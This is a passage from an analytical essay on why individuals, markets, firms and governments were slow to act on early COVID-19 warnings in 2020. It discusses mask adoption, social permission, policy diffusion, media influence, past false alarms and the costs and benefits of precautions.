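| Canada | 28% | 49% |
| United Kingdom | 16% | 21% |

Italy's figure had already risen by 38 percentage points since mid-March, during the worst of its first wave. German states made masks compulsory in shops and on public transport in late April, and France required them on public transport from 11 May. England only recommended them from that date and did not require them on public transport until 15 June, according to *Information sharing practices during the COVID-19 pandemic*. Britain had far more deaths than Germany that spring, so the epidemic's severity cannot explain why Germans were three times as likely to wear masks.

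Singapore is a useful comparison because people there had lived through SARS and were familiar with masks. Its government initially told healthy people not to wear them, and in March only 21 per cent did. The figure was 80 to 86 per cent in China, Hong Kong and Taiwan, and Taiwan's government was rationing masks so that everyone could have some. Singapore made masks compulsory in mid-April. *International COVID-19 tracker update* (Smith, 2020) reported that mask-wearing there rose from 37 to 73 per cent in a week. Familiarity with masks was evidently not enough to make most people wear them against official advice.

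### The Czech Republic

The Czech Republic confirmed its first cases on 1 March and soon ran short of masks. By mid-March, volunteers were sewing cloth masks at home, sharing patterns on Facebook and giving masks to neighbours and hospitals. Campaigners used the slogan "my mask protects you, your mask protects me". From 19 March the government required people to cover their mouth and nose outside their homes, and allowed scarves and homemade masks. WHO was still advising against cloth masks, and the CDC did not change its advice for another two weeks.

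Campaigners said that mask-wearing went from almost nobody to almost everybody in about ten days. None of the international surveys confirms this exactly. The largest study of mask-wearing over time, *Global Trends and Predictors of Face Mask Usage During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020), covers 38 countries but starts in April. Still, there is no serious doubt that mask-wearing spread nationwide within weeks in a European country that had no custom of it.

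The slogan addressed the fear of looking afraid. Someone who wears a mask to protect others is being considerate, and does not have to admit to being frightened or ill. Sewing masks at home also addressed the objection about shortages, since a mask made from an old shirt takes nothing from a hospital. The legal order then gave everyone else an excuse to wear a mask, and people without one became the ones who had to explain themselves. Because the sewing, the campaign and the order all came within about two weeks, nobody can say how much each contributed. The order probably helped keep the habit going, since *Global trends and predictors of face mask usage during the COVID-19 pandemic*, the published version of the 38-country study, lists the Czech Republic among the countries where mask wearing was irregular later in 2020, after the government had relaxed its rules for the summer.

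How fast Czechs adopted masks doesn't show how well the masks worked. The country had few deaths that spring, but one of Europe's highest death rates the following winter, when masks were compulsory again. The government also closed schools and shops in both periods, so neither outcome isolates the effect of masks. *Effects of Face Mask Mandates on COVID-19 Transmission in 51 Countries* found that recommending masks without requiring them had no significant effect on the virus's spread, though that part of the analysis included only ten places with such recommendations.

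### Tufekci's article and the CDC's reversal

Tufekci, then at the University of North Carolina, concluded in early March that the official advice was wrong. She posted her argument on Twitter and hoped someone with more authority, such as a former CDC director, would take it up. When nobody did, she wrote an article for The New York Times.

Hot Air's *Why telling people they don't need masks backfired* (2020) reprints part of it. Tufekci asked how masks could protect health workers but nobody else. She also rejected the argument that untrained people would wear them badly, pointing out that people often wash their hands badly too. Alexander partly disagreed. He thought surgical masks were simple enough, but that most people would fail to fit an N95 respirator, a tight mask that filters fine particles. According to the UNC School of Information and Library Science's *Zeynep Tufekci*, Tufekci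 wanted officials to tell people the "full painful truth" about the shortage and ask hoarders to donate masks to local medical workers.

She claimed in her title that the official message had backfired by making people distrust the authorities. The LessWrong post *Why telling people they don't need masks backfired*, which borrowed her title, found this plausible but objected that her article gave no evidence that it had happened.

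The reaction to the article is better evidence about social permission than the article itself. Tufekci told Conversations with Tyler that she had expected it to end her public writing career, but published it anyway because she had tenure. Instead, people in the medical professions emailed to thank her, and she wondered why they had not written it themselves. The New York Times' *How Zeynep Tufekci Keeps Getting the Big Things Right* reports that S. Vincent Rajkumar, a doctor and professor at the Mayo Clinic, "couldn't believe his ears" when the CDC said people did not need masks, but said nothing until her article appeared.

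This is close to pluralistic ignorance among people with relevant expertise. But Tufekci heard mainly from people who agreed with her, and she was speaking in 2021, after her view had become widely accepted. She also said that some of the experts who stayed silent had convinced themselves that masks might be harmful, so not all of them were hiding disagreement. Others may have stayed quiet because they thought contradicting health agencies during an emergency would do harm, a worry Tufekci shared.

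On 3 April the CDC recommended cloth face coverings in public places where people could not easily keep their distance. The Hill's *CDC recommends face coverings for people leaving home* (2020) reports that the CDC cited new research showing that people without symptoms could spread the virus. This was a good reason to change the advice, because if masks stop infected people from infecting others, and people can be infectious without knowing it, everyone has a reason to wear one. But the CDC was recommending the kind of mask with the weakest evidence behind it, so it had probably relaxed its standard of proof as well. Tufekci's article may have helped prompt the change, but nobody has shown that it did.

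President Trump announced the mask recommendation and immediately said he did not think he would follow it. He was unusually frank about caring how the precaution would look. Good Morning America quotes him saying that he could not see himself in a mask at the Resolute Desk, greeting "presidents, prime ministers, dictators, kings, queens".

Many Americans wore masks anyway. Gallup found that the share who had worn one outside their home rose from 38 to 62 per cent in a single week in April. Some cities and states had begun to require masks, so the rise was not due to the CDC alone. Gallup's polling began four days after the CDC's announcement, and the initial 38 per cent was already far above the level in March, which suggests that many people had not waited for the CDC's permission.

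### How other people affected mask-wearing

A survey in Spain comes closest to measuring the influence of neighbours. Barceló and Sheen (2020), in *Voluntary adoption of social welfare-enhancing behavior*, questioned about 4,000 people between 24 March and 2 April, when Spain was under lockdown but had no policy on masks. About 49 per cent wore a mask at least occasionally, and 41 per cent never did. People were more likely to wear one if others in their province did, even after adjusting for age, education, occupation and the number of local cases.

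The number of cases made no difference overall, but it mattered in provinces where masks were rare. One reading is that people need a strong reason to be among the first to wear a mask, and a much weaker one once masks are common. But neighbours share pharmacies and local news, so a province with plenty of masks in its shops would show the same pattern without anyone copying anyone else. People who were very concerned about infection had about two and a half times the odds of wearing masks more often, compared with those who were not concerned at all. Extroverts were slightly more likely to wear masks, which Barceló and Sheen had predicted because extroverts are less afraid of other people's judgement.

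In *Experimental evidence that changing beliefs about mask efficacy and social norms increase mask wearing*, Bokemper, Cucciniello and colleagues (2021) avoided the problem of shared surroundings by running an experiment in the United States and Italy. They concluded that people wear masks more when they come to believe that masks work and that wearing them is the norm. Embarrassment was therefore at most part of the obstacle, since doubts about whether masks worked also mattered.

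In mid-May, YouGov asked Britons how they felt in a mask, or how they expected to feel if they did not wear one.

| Feeling | Wearers who felt it | Non-wearers who expected to |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 77% | 27% |
| Self-conscious | 40% | 52% |
| Silly | 35% | 52% |
| Embarrassed | 34% | 47% |

YouGov concluded that people were more worried about masks than they needed to be. That may be true, but people who embarrass easily were probably less likely to wear a mask, which would produce the same difference between wearers and non-wearers. The survey also recorded people's feelings about themselves rather than onlookers' opinions of them. Even so, two months into a lockdown and just after the government had recommended masks, nearly half of non-wearers expected to feel embarrassed wearing one. Discomfort was the most common expectation, at 76 per cent.

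Mask mandates seem to have changed behaviour mainly where they applied. *Heterogeneous impact of mask mandates on U.S. masking behavior* compared the two weeks before American mandates with the two weeks after. The estimated share of people wearing masks in grocery shops rose from 73.7 to 83.5 per cent, though it was already increasing. Among family and friends, the mandates added only about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from no effect. This suggests that the mandates did not work mainly by making masks respectable, since that should also have led people to wear them more often at a friend's house. People seem to have treated masks as a rule for shops, perhaps because they trusted their friends not to be infectious.

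## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The permission explanation requires that people were worried in private but held back because of how others would see them. Some of the seven cases include such people, but in others they are hard to find.

| Case | Private belief | What they did, and when | Cost of moving early | Who had already moved | What released action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
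| Private individuals | Some worried; others trusted calm markets and officials | Some stocked up in early February; Falkovich's essay appeared on 27 February | About $100 of food, and some ridicule | Half of Canadians were taking some precaution | Friends who were preparing; news from Italy; the CDC's warning |
| Markets and forecasters | A small chance of disaster | Heavy selling began on 24 February | Missing a 5 per cent rise | Chinese investors, on 3 February | Outbreaks in Italy and Iran |
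| Firms and event organisers | Unknown; in public, few called the danger high | LG left the Barcelona fair on 5 February; the GSMA cancelled it on 12 February | Lost business and fees already paid | A growing list of rivals and customers | Other companies' withdrawals |
| Taiwan and South Korea | Officials suspected a serious outbreak | Taiwan checked flights from 31 December; South Korea called in test makers on 27 January | Few staff for the checks; less reliable tests | Almost nobody outside China | Memories of SARS and MERS, with laws and routines to match |
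| United Kingdom | Ministers mostly thought the country was ready | Voluntary measures on 16 March, lockdown on 23 March | Economic harm, and perhaps public patience | East Asia, Italy, then Spain and France | Faster growth than expected; other countries' lockdowns |
| American health officials and the Bay Area | Alarm among advisers, disbelief among many who could decide | CDC warning on 25 February; Bay Area order on 16 March | A president's anger; lost tourism; hostility to Chinatown | China and Italy | Local cases, and counties acting together |
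| Face masks | Many people were afraid; some doctors doubted the official advice | Czech order on 19 March; new CDC advice on 3 April | Embarrassment, and fewer masks for hospitals | Much of East Asia | Homemade masks, legal orders and new advice |

### Where the permission explanation fits

The collapse of the Barcelona trade fair best fits the idea that people wait for social permission to act on warnings. In its last two days, large companies reversed their plans although official advice had not changed. But nobody has published what their managers thought in private, and each withdrawal also gave the remaining companies a business reason to leave.

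The explanation partly fits private individuals. The Natural Historian's *A Letter of Concern* (2020) is a letter that a blogger sent to friends and family on 25 February, after debating "for several weeks" whether to write. The blogger expected to sound alarming because most people were dismissive, and finally wrote because of the events of the previous weekend, when Italy locked down towns near Milan. The explanation fits this blogger, who kept a worry private until events made it easier to share, but not people who weren't worried, such as the Australian reader who trusted the markets.

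This explanation also partly fits face masks and the American officials. People expected to feel silly in a mask, and at least one senior doctor kept quiet about the official advice, but that advice and the shortage of masks probably deterred more people from wearing masks than embarrassment did. Health staff in New York feared losing their jobs if they spoke up, while in Seattle the main obstacle to testing was legal.

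The other cases fit the social permission explanation poorly. Investors could sell without being noticed, but they still waited until the outbreak in Italy. British ministers mostly believed their own reassurances. Taiwanese and South Korean officials had good reasons to believe the danger was real and had the powers to act on it, although practice had probably also made early action less awkward.

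Most of the people whose private worries are documented had little power. The New York health staff could not close the schools, and the doctor who doubted the CDC's advice on masks could not rewrite it. The people who could decide, such as Hancock and de Blasio, mostly seem not to have believed the danger was so great. Their subordinates' silence might have helped keep them calm, and a lack of permission lower down would then look like honest disbelief at the top. But silence cannot be the main reason for the disbelief, because Mecher, Navarro and San Francisco's health director all spoke plainly, and only the health director persuaded the person in charge.

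### Governments and their neighbours

Any single case might have a local explanation. Statistical studies of many governments, viewers or shoppers make such explanations less plausible, but rarely show motives.

Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries*, asked whether governments responded to their own epidemics or to one another. They recorded when 36 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, introduced five nationwide measures between 15 January and 30 March 2020: closing schools, closing workplaces, cancelling public events, restricting movement and running information campaigns. Almost 80 per cent of the countries adopted the same four measures within two weeks in March, although their outbreaks, hospitals and populations differed widely.

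The study used 138 adoptions to estimate how quickly a government adopted each measure after its country's first case. Each country in the same region that already had a measure raised the rate of adoption by about 32 per cent, with a plausible range of 13 to 54 per cent. Four such countries would roughly triple the rate (1.32⁴ ≈ 3.0). A country's own death rate poorly predicted when it acted, and using confirmed cases instead did not change the main results.

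Some of what looks like a cascade may have been countries reacting to the same news rather than copying each other. The model counts days from each country's first case, not from a fixed date, and as March went on, more neighbours acted while the news from Italian hospitals got worse. Adoptions across the whole OECD had a weaker effect than adoptions nearby, which is some evidence that neighbours mattered, though outbreaks also spread regionally.

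Sebhatu and colleagues leave open whether governments were learning from each other or imitating each other. Two weeks was hardly long enough to learn whether the measures worked, because infections take more than a week to show up in hospital figures. Governments could still have learned that voters would accept the measures, as Ferguson said he and his colleagues had learned from Italy. Knowing this is close to having permission, but it is also useful to a government that does not care how it looks.

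Governments may also have been afraid of looking slow. Sebhatu and colleagues suggest that adopting a measure when others do protects leaders from being criticized as laggards. Unlike the fear of looking alarmist, this fear pushes governments to act, but only once many others have. Katja Grace's essay for AI Impacts describes a similar pressure on individuals. Grace felt embarrassed wearing a heavy respirator where nobody else had one, and a friend found it about as hard to go without a mask where everyone else wore one. Grace concluded that people mostly dislike standing out, and that looking afraid is only one way of doing so. If so, the same dislike would have delayed precautions in February and sped them up in March.

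The study also found that more democratic countries acted more slowly but were more influenced by their neighbours. Elected leaders may have a greater need for an example to point to. But the effect of democracy on speed was barely statistically significant, so it only weakly supports this explanation.

### Carlson's viewers and Hannity's

In February 2020 the two most popular cable news programmes in the United States, both opinion programmes on Fox News, covered the coronavirus very differently. Their content in 2019 had been similar. Tucker Carlson devoted much of his programme to the virus on 28 January and kept returning to it, blaming China. Sean Hannity barely mentioned it until the end of February, then accused Democrats of using it as a political weapon. By mid-March he too was treating it as serious.

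In *Opinions as Facts*, Bursztyn, Rao and colleagues (2022) used this split to measure how a trusted voice can affect behaviour. On 3 April 2020 they surveyed 1,045 Republicans aged 55 or older who watched Fox News at least once a week. Hannity's viewers reported changing their behaviour four or five days later than viewers of other Fox programmes, and Carlson's three or four days earlier. Carlson's viewers were also about 12 percentage points more likely than others to report a change before 1 March, and Hannity's about 11 points less likely.

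People remember dates badly, and cautious people may already have preferred Carlson, so the researchers turned to cases and deaths by county. Hannity's popularity in a county could still reflect something else that affects cases and deaths, so they also predicted his audience from two measures unrelated to his views: how many households not watching Fox had a television on during his hour, and how popular Fox was at other times of the evening. Where both were high, more people would watch Hannity out of habit.

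| Extra deaths where Hannity's audience was larger relative to Carlson's (by one standard deviation) | 28 March | 11 April |
|---|---|---|
| Simple comparison of similar counties | 4 per cent | 9 per cent |
| Comparison using predicted audiences | 26 per cent | 33 per cent |

The methods give estimates that point in the same direction but differ in size, and the last figure is only weakly significant. The timing supports the finding. The two programmes differed most in mid-February, their viewers' behaviour differed most about two weeks later, and the differences in cases and then deaths followed. The effect on cases faded as the hosts' messages converged.

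Carlson may have changed what his viewers believed, or made them feel that a loyal conservative could take the virus seriously. Their behaviour suggests that belief mattered more. The changes people mentioned most often were washing their hands and keeping their distance, and handwashing needs no social permission. In a later experiment, Bursztyn and colleagues offered Fox viewers a reward for guessing a statistic, such as the unemployment rate or the number of COVID-19 cases, and let them choose a clip to help. About 75 per cent chose an opinion programme over ordinary news, whether the prize was $10 or $100, which suggests that they treated these hosts as sources of fact.

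Loyalty may still have played a part. Grace notes that people mainly fear criticism from their own community, and that a worry can come to mark a person as belonging to one political side. By blaming China, Carlson gave conservatives a way to be alarmed without agreeing with their opponents. Hannity made alarm sound like something Democrats did. The survey had no question about what viewers' friends would think of them, so it cannot separate this effect from simple persuasion.

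### Shoppers on two sides of a border

If people had been waiting for official permission, stay-at-home orders should have changed their behaviour a great deal. Goolsbee and Syverson (2020), in *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, tested this with phone-location data on visits to 2.25 million American businesses between 1 March and 16 May. They compared similar businesses in the same local economy under different rules. For example, Moline and Rock Island in Illinois were under an order, while Davenport and Bettendorf, just across the border in Iowa, never had one.

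Visits fell by about 60 per cent by mid-April, but the orders explained only about 7 percentage points of the fall. A cruder comparison that ignored how frightened people were in each area had made the orders' effect look about ten times as large. Visits began to fall before most orders took effect and fell further where more local people had died. When places lifted their orders, visits rose by only about 5 per cent.

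Shoppers also avoided crowds. NBER's *Consumers' Fear of Virus Outweighs Lockdown's Impact on Business* (2020) reports that visits fell by 70 per cent at the busiest fifth of businesses in each industry, but by 45 per cent at the quietest fifth. Someone who switches to a quieter shop is avoiding infection rather than copying other people, so this is good evidence that many people acted on their own fear.

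It is weaker evidence against social permission than it first appears. People in Davenport watch the same local news as people in Moline and could easily have taken an order across the river as a sign that staying at home was now normal. The study would count that response as voluntary, because it measures only the difference between the two sides. The weekly data also begin in March, after the month in which permission should have mattered most. (Syverson cautioned, according to Chicago Booth, that the result does not mean lockdowns are ineffectual.)

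### Officials' fear of panic

On 11 March, risk communication specialists Peter Sandman and Jody Lanard published a commentary on Sandman's website. CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre, reprinted it as *Strange COVID-19 bedfellows*. It describes friends who said they were very anxious about the virus, then mentioned a planned week in Hawaii or a train trip to dinner in New York. Some of the people who behaved this way had spent decades preparing professionally for a pandemic.

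Sandman and Lanard thought people doubted their own alarm, and that fear of mockery and mixed official messages made the doubt worse. They believed officials were in the same position, afraid of being attacked for ruining the stock market or forcing people to cancel weddings, and suspected that this fear explained the officials' late and halfway measures. They quote Michael Leavitt, the American health secretary in 2007: "Everything you say in advance of a pandemic seems alarmist."

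This is one of the clearest statements of the permission account from the time, but its evidence is a handful of conversations. It also doesn't separate the fear of ridicule from the fear of causing panic. The distinction matters because a respected ally or a rival's example could reassure an official who fears ridicule, but one who fears causing panic needs evidence that people can bear bad news.

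Sandman thought they could, and in an email to a journalist on 25 February he suggested asking whether anyone in one's own family or office was panicking (Sandman, 2020). He defined panicking as doing something harmful that one would never otherwise do, which excludes buying extra food. In the commentary, he and Lanard also argued that officials who accuse the public of panic are often projecting their own feelings. This is possible but would be hard to test.

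They cited as an example the head of WHO, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, who wrote on 28 February that the greatest enemy was not the virus but "fear, rumours and stigma". In their view, complacency was plainly the bigger problem. They were probably right, but stigma was real too, as the attacks in San Francisco's Chinatown show.

Writing from Hong Kong on 21 February, Peckham (2020) took the opposite view in *The covid-19 outbreak has shown we need strategies to manage panic*. Peckham, a historian of epidemics, described queues outside pharmacies before dawn and shelves empty of rice. Some people rushed to the shops because they expected others to panic later. This is sensible for each shopper but bad for everyone. More seriously, lists of the homes of suspected patients were circulating online. Even so, Peckham wanted more research on panic and better communication, and did not recommend hiding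 the danger.

Singapore's prime minister, Lee Hsien Loong, showed that a leader could be frank. In early February he told the public that if the virus spread widely, hospitals would not be able to isolate every case and the government would change its strategy. He said he was telling them this to prepare them mentally. Shoppers in Singapore were buying in bulk that month as well, so frankness did not prevent a rush on the shops. It is unclear whether his candour made the rush worse or calmed it.

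American experts were less consistent. On 4 February Sandman (2020) urged officials to stop telling people that containment would work, writing that Anthony Fauci, head of the government's infectious disease institute, and nearly every other expert expected a pandemic. But Bursztyn and colleagues list Fauci among those who suggested for much of February that the virus would probably be contained. Fauci may have changed his mind, or expected a pandemic abroad that did little harm at home. Either way, someone looking for an expert's permission to prepare could have found an equally respectable reason to wait.

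Quartz reported that Lanard advised officials to make the public as afraid, or as unafraid, as they were themselves. This would have helped where officials were more alarmed than they let on. It would have changed nothing in Britain, where ministers' public calm was sincere. Britain is also poor evidence that fear of panic was the main cause of delay, because ministers who were only trying to keep the public calm would still have quietly built up testing.

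### Was 11 March the alarm?

If any event served as a fire alarm for COVID-19, it was the news of 11 March, which included WHO calling the outbreak a pandemic and the NBA suspending its season. The news reached most Americans within a day, so it could create common knowledge. Just before then, Sandman and Lanard's friends were still planning holidays. Over the following week, universities closed, New York declared an emergency and the Bay Area told people to stay at home.

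Much of the change had started earlier. Investors had been selling heavily since 24 February, and Americans were searching less for bars and restaurants by 8 March. Coverage of the virus filled 10 to 15 per cent of cable news airtime in mid-February, according to research that Bursztyn and colleagues cite. It began to climb sharply in the last week of the month and settled at about 70 per cent by 16 March, so the increase seems to have been rapid but spread over weeks. Sebhatu and colleagues added the date of WHO's announcement to their model, and their main results did not change. That test is limited because the date overlaps closely with the weeks when neighbouring countries were acting.

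The news of 11 March also did not settle how much to do. Britain took another 12 days to order a lockdown, and New York's order took effect on 22 March. Grace explains why this is to be expected in a piece published by AI Impacts. She argues that an alarm may convince everyone that it is reasonable to go and take a look, but a person who thinks it is time to jump out of the window will still feel foolish saying so. By this account, the news made it easy to cancel a basketball game, but whether to close a whole city was still open to argument.

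Grace describes concern about COVID-19 as rising and falling in waves, with wide differences between individuals, plenty of criticism in both directions and perhaps no point at which nearly everyone agreed. This description, written in 2021, covers more than a year, including long quarrels about masks and reopening. It is fair for the whole period, but 11 March may still have mattered a great deal for a few days in one country. The date had no such importance in Taiwan, where officials had been inspecting flights since December.

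The evidence therefore supports several local alarms better than one global alarm. Investors reacted to the news from Italy, exhibitors in Barcelona to each other's withdrawals, and many Americans probably to the events of 11 March. Each alarm followed weeks of growing worry, as Grace's account of people trading slightly more anxious remarks would predict. Yudkowsky's theory better explains the speed of the final change, especially in Barcelona, where an event that was going ahead on Monday had been cancelled by Wednesday night.

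### What the early movers had

Early movers tended to have at least one of five advantages. Grace lists most of these as ways to free people from embarrassment. But some people with the same advantages acted late or could not act.

| Advantage | Early movers who had it | Others who had it |
|---|---|---|
| A plan or trigger agreed in advance | H-E-B, Coinbase | The British government, whose plan reassured ministers |
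| A reason unrelated to one's own fear | Exhibitors citing a duty to staff; Czechs protecting others | Americans who could cite the CDC from 25 February but waited |
| Recent experience | Taiwan with SARS, South Korea with MERS | Canada, which kept its borders open until mid-March |
| Allies | Rationalists with worried friends; the Bay Area's health officers | The officials on the Red Dawn emails |
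| Little to lose | Tufekci, who had tenure; technology firms used to remote work | Investors, who could sell in private |

A plan helped when it specified what to do next. H-E-B's staff compared their plan with events in China and started rehearsing, whereas British ministers seem to have been reassured just by having one. True pre-agreed triggers were rare. The best example is Taiwan's rule for closing schools, and Coinbase's published tiers came close.

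An impersonal reason takes almost no effort to provide, so it may be the easiest advantage to copy. Grace suggests putting the drinks outside at a crowded party, so that nervous guests have another reason to go out. But an excuse only helps people who already want to act, so it would not have moved a British minister who thought the country was ready.

Recent experience changed beliefs, laws and equipment as well as removing embarrassment. Sebhatu and colleagues could not test its effect, because Canada was the only country in their sample with more than 100 cases of SARS. But Canada closed its border late, which suggests that experience alone was not enough.

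Grace thinks that even one ally can make a large difference, and that people raise a worry more easily with one friend than with a full room. The Bay Area's small group of health officers fits this well, but they also had the legal power to give orders. The experts on the Red Dawn emails lacked that power, so having allies mostly meant having people who shared their worry.

People with little to lose could ignore their critics or did not care what they thought. Trump's restrictions on travel from China, which began on 2 February, are an awkward example because he was otherwise playing the virus down. In an interview with the Public Affairs Council, Sandman recalled that the left called the measure racist and most public health officials called it ineffective, because it broke their rule against restricting travel. Trump had long presented himself as tough on China, so disapproval from either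 group did him little harm with his own supporters. A health official who proposed the same measure would have had to defend it to colleagues.

Investors are the strongest evidence that these advantages do not guarantee early action. They had little reason to fear ridicule and a great deal to gain, yet most still waited until the outbreak in Italy. The advantages make it easier for people to act on a belief, but do not lead them to form it. They also make it easier to act on a danger that never arrives, as Taiwan did when it opened its command centre for Zika in 2016.

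## Was it reasonable to wait? False alarms and overreaction

People study early 2020 because the warnings proved correct. Nobody studies the families who ignored warnings about Ebola in 2014 and came to no harm. Anyone who looks only at warnings that came true will conclude that waiting is foolish. A fair judgement of the people who waited also has to count false alarms, meaning warnings that prompted or called for action against a harm that did not come. By February 2020, health officials could remember at least three outbreaks that seemed to have led to false alarms.

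### Alarms that came to little

In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, fell ill, and one died. Laboratories identified a flu strain similar to the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919, and tests showed it had spread to more than 200 recruits. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. Sencer and Millar report in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006) that 45 million people received the vaccine within ten weeks. Officials halted the programme on 16 December because vaccinated people seemed more likely than others to develop Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. By then the flu season had begun, and nobody had found the new strain spreading beyond the base.

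Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* puts the direct cost at more than $124 million, and the cost of the 4,100 lawsuits that followed at about another $100 million. The next health secretary dismissed Sencer, the CDC's director. Thirty years later, Sencer and Millar still thought it "better to err on the side of overreaction than underreaction".

In 2009, a different swine flu did spread around the world. France's health minister, Roselyne Bachelot, ordered almost 94 million doses of vaccine, according to Terra Nova's *Du H1N1 au Covid-19* (2020), but fewer than 6 million people agreed to be vaccinated. The Irish Times' *France pays a high price for ignoring those who predicted a pandemic* reports that the epidemic killed 342 people in France and that critics accused her of squandering €1 billion.

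Other European politicians made similar complaints. Flynn's *The handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (2010), a report for the Council of Europe, accused WHO and national governments of wasting public money and causing "unjustified scares and fears". The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe's *Handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (2010) adopted much of this criticism. Flynn also described the "sleeping contracts" that several governments had signed with vaccine makers, which took effect when WHO declared a pandemic. These pre-agreed triggers worked as designed, but WHO based its declaration on how widely the virus had spread, not on how deadly it was, so the contracts committed governments to buying vaccine for a fairly mild disease.

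Although mild, the 2009 H1N1 pandemic still killed many people. Laboratories had confirmed about 18,000 deaths worldwide by April 2010, but *Preliminary Estimates of Mortality and Years of Life Lost* calls such counts the "tip of the iceberg", and *PIPDeploy* gives a later estimate of 284,000 deaths in the first year. Some of the spare vaccine doses were the result of late supply rather than overreaction. According to *Reflections on Pandemic (H1N1) 2009 and the International Response*, little vaccine was available in the northern hemisphere until the autumn wave had nearly peaked, which lowered demand.

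The third alarm was Ebola. In 2014 Zeynep Tufekci, who later challenged the official advice on masks, quoted the CDC in warning of a million cases within months. There were about 30,000. CDC's *Questions and Answers* (2014) projected about 550,000 cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million after correcting for unreported cases. The projection assumed that governments would do nothing more and people would not change their behaviour. Meltzer (2014) presented the model as a tool for planning the response. Foreign governments then sent help, and West Africans changed how they cared for the sick and buried the dead, so nobody can say how wrong the projection was. Still, a newspaper reader who remembered only the forecast of a million cases had some reason to discount the next warning.

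### A failure of decision

In his Slate Star Codex essay on the failures of early 2020, Scott Alexander defended Tufekci's Ebola warning. He argued that she had never claimed to know that Ebola would infect a million people, only that it might and that governments should prepare. She said the same about the coronavirus. Judged as forecasts, only one of her two warnings was right, but Alexander thought her advice was good both times.

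He thought that predicting the pandemic in mid-February had been really hard. He cited the superforecasters' 3 per cent as an example and admitted that he had not predicted the pandemic either. But he did not think people needed a confident prediction to act. He asked how likely journalists had thought a disaster was when they wrote that the virus would probably not be one. If they had thought 10 per cent, the headline should have been that there was a 10 per cent chance of a pandemic that would kill hundreds of thousands of people and wreck the economy. In his view, people had treated the danger as unreal until somebody proved it.

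Alexander illustrated the difference between belief and decision with a survey about cryonics, the practice of freezing the dead in the hope that future doctors can revive them. Frequent users of a forum on reasoning, many of whom had paid for cryonics, gave it a 12 per cent chance of working, while a comparison group with no interest in it gave it 15 per cent. The people who had paid were no more optimistic, but thought a small chance was worth the price. Similarly, Kelsey Piper wrote in Vox on 6 February that the virus "likely won't be a nightmare pandemic", but she also urged readers to stock up, which was the right advice even though her prediction was wrong.

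This explanation competes with social permission, because someone who ignores every danger below 50 per cent will wait even when nobody is watching. It also depends on how burdensome the precaution is. Alexander believed that a 10 or 20 per cent chance of averting catastrophe would have justified "tough measures" such as quarantine and social distancing, as well as buying groceries.

### When a precaution pays

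Suppose a precaution causes a loss of *C* whether or not the danger is real, and prevents a loss of *L* if it is. If the chance that the danger is real is *p*, the precaution reduces losses on average when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, which is the same as *p* being greater than *C*/*L*.

For a household, *C* is about $100, Falkovich's price for a month of supplies. *L* takes some guesswork. Suppose the supplies let a couple skip enough shopping trips at the height of an epidemic to cut each person's chance of infection by 1 percentage point. At a fatality rate of 0.5 per cent, this cuts each person's chance of dying by 1 in 20,000. American agencies value each death prevented at roughly $10 million when they assess safety rules, so the reduction is worth $500 per person, or $1,000 for the couple. The supplies then pay if the chance of a disaster is above 10 per cent. If the couple eventually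 eat most of the food and waste only $20, they need a chance of just 2 per cent. (A couple in their twenties would have a much lower risk of dying, so most of their benefit would come from avoiding shortages.)

Suppose that closing a city of a million people for eight weeks costs $2,500 per resident, about a quarter of what the average American produces in that time, or $2.5 billion in total. If half the residents would otherwise catch the virus and 0.5 per cent of those would die, an outbreak would kill 2,500 people. Preventing half of those deaths would be worth $12.5 billion at $10 million per life, so closing is worthwhile if the chance of such an outbreak is above 20 per cent.

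The last column of the table assumes ten alarms, nine of them false, with the household or city taking the same precaution every time.

| Precaution | Cost each time | Loss prevented if the danger is real | Chance at which it pays | Net result after ten alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household supplies, all wasted | $100 | $1,000 | 10% | Breaks even |
| Household supplies, mostly eaten | $20 | $1,000 | 2% | Gains $800 |
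| Closing a city for eight weeks | $2.5 billion | $12.5 billion | 20% | Loses $12.5 billion |

A household that eats its supplies could tolerate 49 false alarms for each true one, but the city could tolerate only four. In practice the household could tolerate even more, because dried beans bought for one alarm would last until the next.

The city's figures are much less certain. At a fatality rate of 1 per cent, closing would be worth its cost if the chance of an epidemic were 10 per cent. If officials valued each life at $2 million, closing would barely be worth its cost even if the epidemic were certain. The calculation also leaves out lost schooling, loneliness and long illness, and assumes that closing prevents deaths rather than postponing them.

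Alexander's argument therefore supports stocking up on groceries much better than it supports closing cities. In February, a city could order tests, ask employers to plan for home working, and wait for signs of local spread without closing. The Bay Area's health officers already knew of well over 100 cases by the time they acted, so they were not relying on a 10 per cent chance. But waiting for better evidence is sensible only if somebody is collecting it, and in February American laboratories were testing very few people.

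The 1976 programme looks better by this reckoning than its reputation suggests. Hansen and Tickner cite an estimate that the 1968 flu pandemic cost the United States $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented half of a similar loss, the programme's $137 million budget would have broken even at a 7 per cent chance of a pandemic. Including state spending and legal costs raises the break-even chance to about 13 per cent. Scientists at the time probably put the chance much higher, because they believed that every new flu strain had caused a major epidemic.

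The officials reasoned much as Alexander would have wanted. They told the health secretary that the government could "tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". One adviser had suggested making the vaccine but storing it until the flu reappeared. That would have kept most of the protection without causing side effects in healthy people, but other officials thought distributing it would take too long once people were falling ill.

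Embarrassment also raises the chance of disaster at which stocking up is worthwhile. If the couple who would waste only $20 of food would pay another $100 to avoid looking foolish when they bought it, that chance rises from 2 to 12 per cent. In late February, Metaculus forecasters put the chance of a billion infections at 9 per cent. A couple who took that as their own chance of disaster would have stocked up unless their friends were watching.

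### Who gets the blame

Matthew Barnett, a forecaster who had warned in January of a possible pandemic, explained in late February 2020 why experts might prefer to sound calm. They would look wise if the virus was mild, and if it was terrible they could say that nobody had seen it coming, which most people would believe. People who had raised the alarm would look silly if the virus was mild and get little credit if it was terrible, because everyone knows that those who predict doom every year are occasionally right. An expert who cared only about reputation would therefore stay calm even if a disaster was fairly likely.

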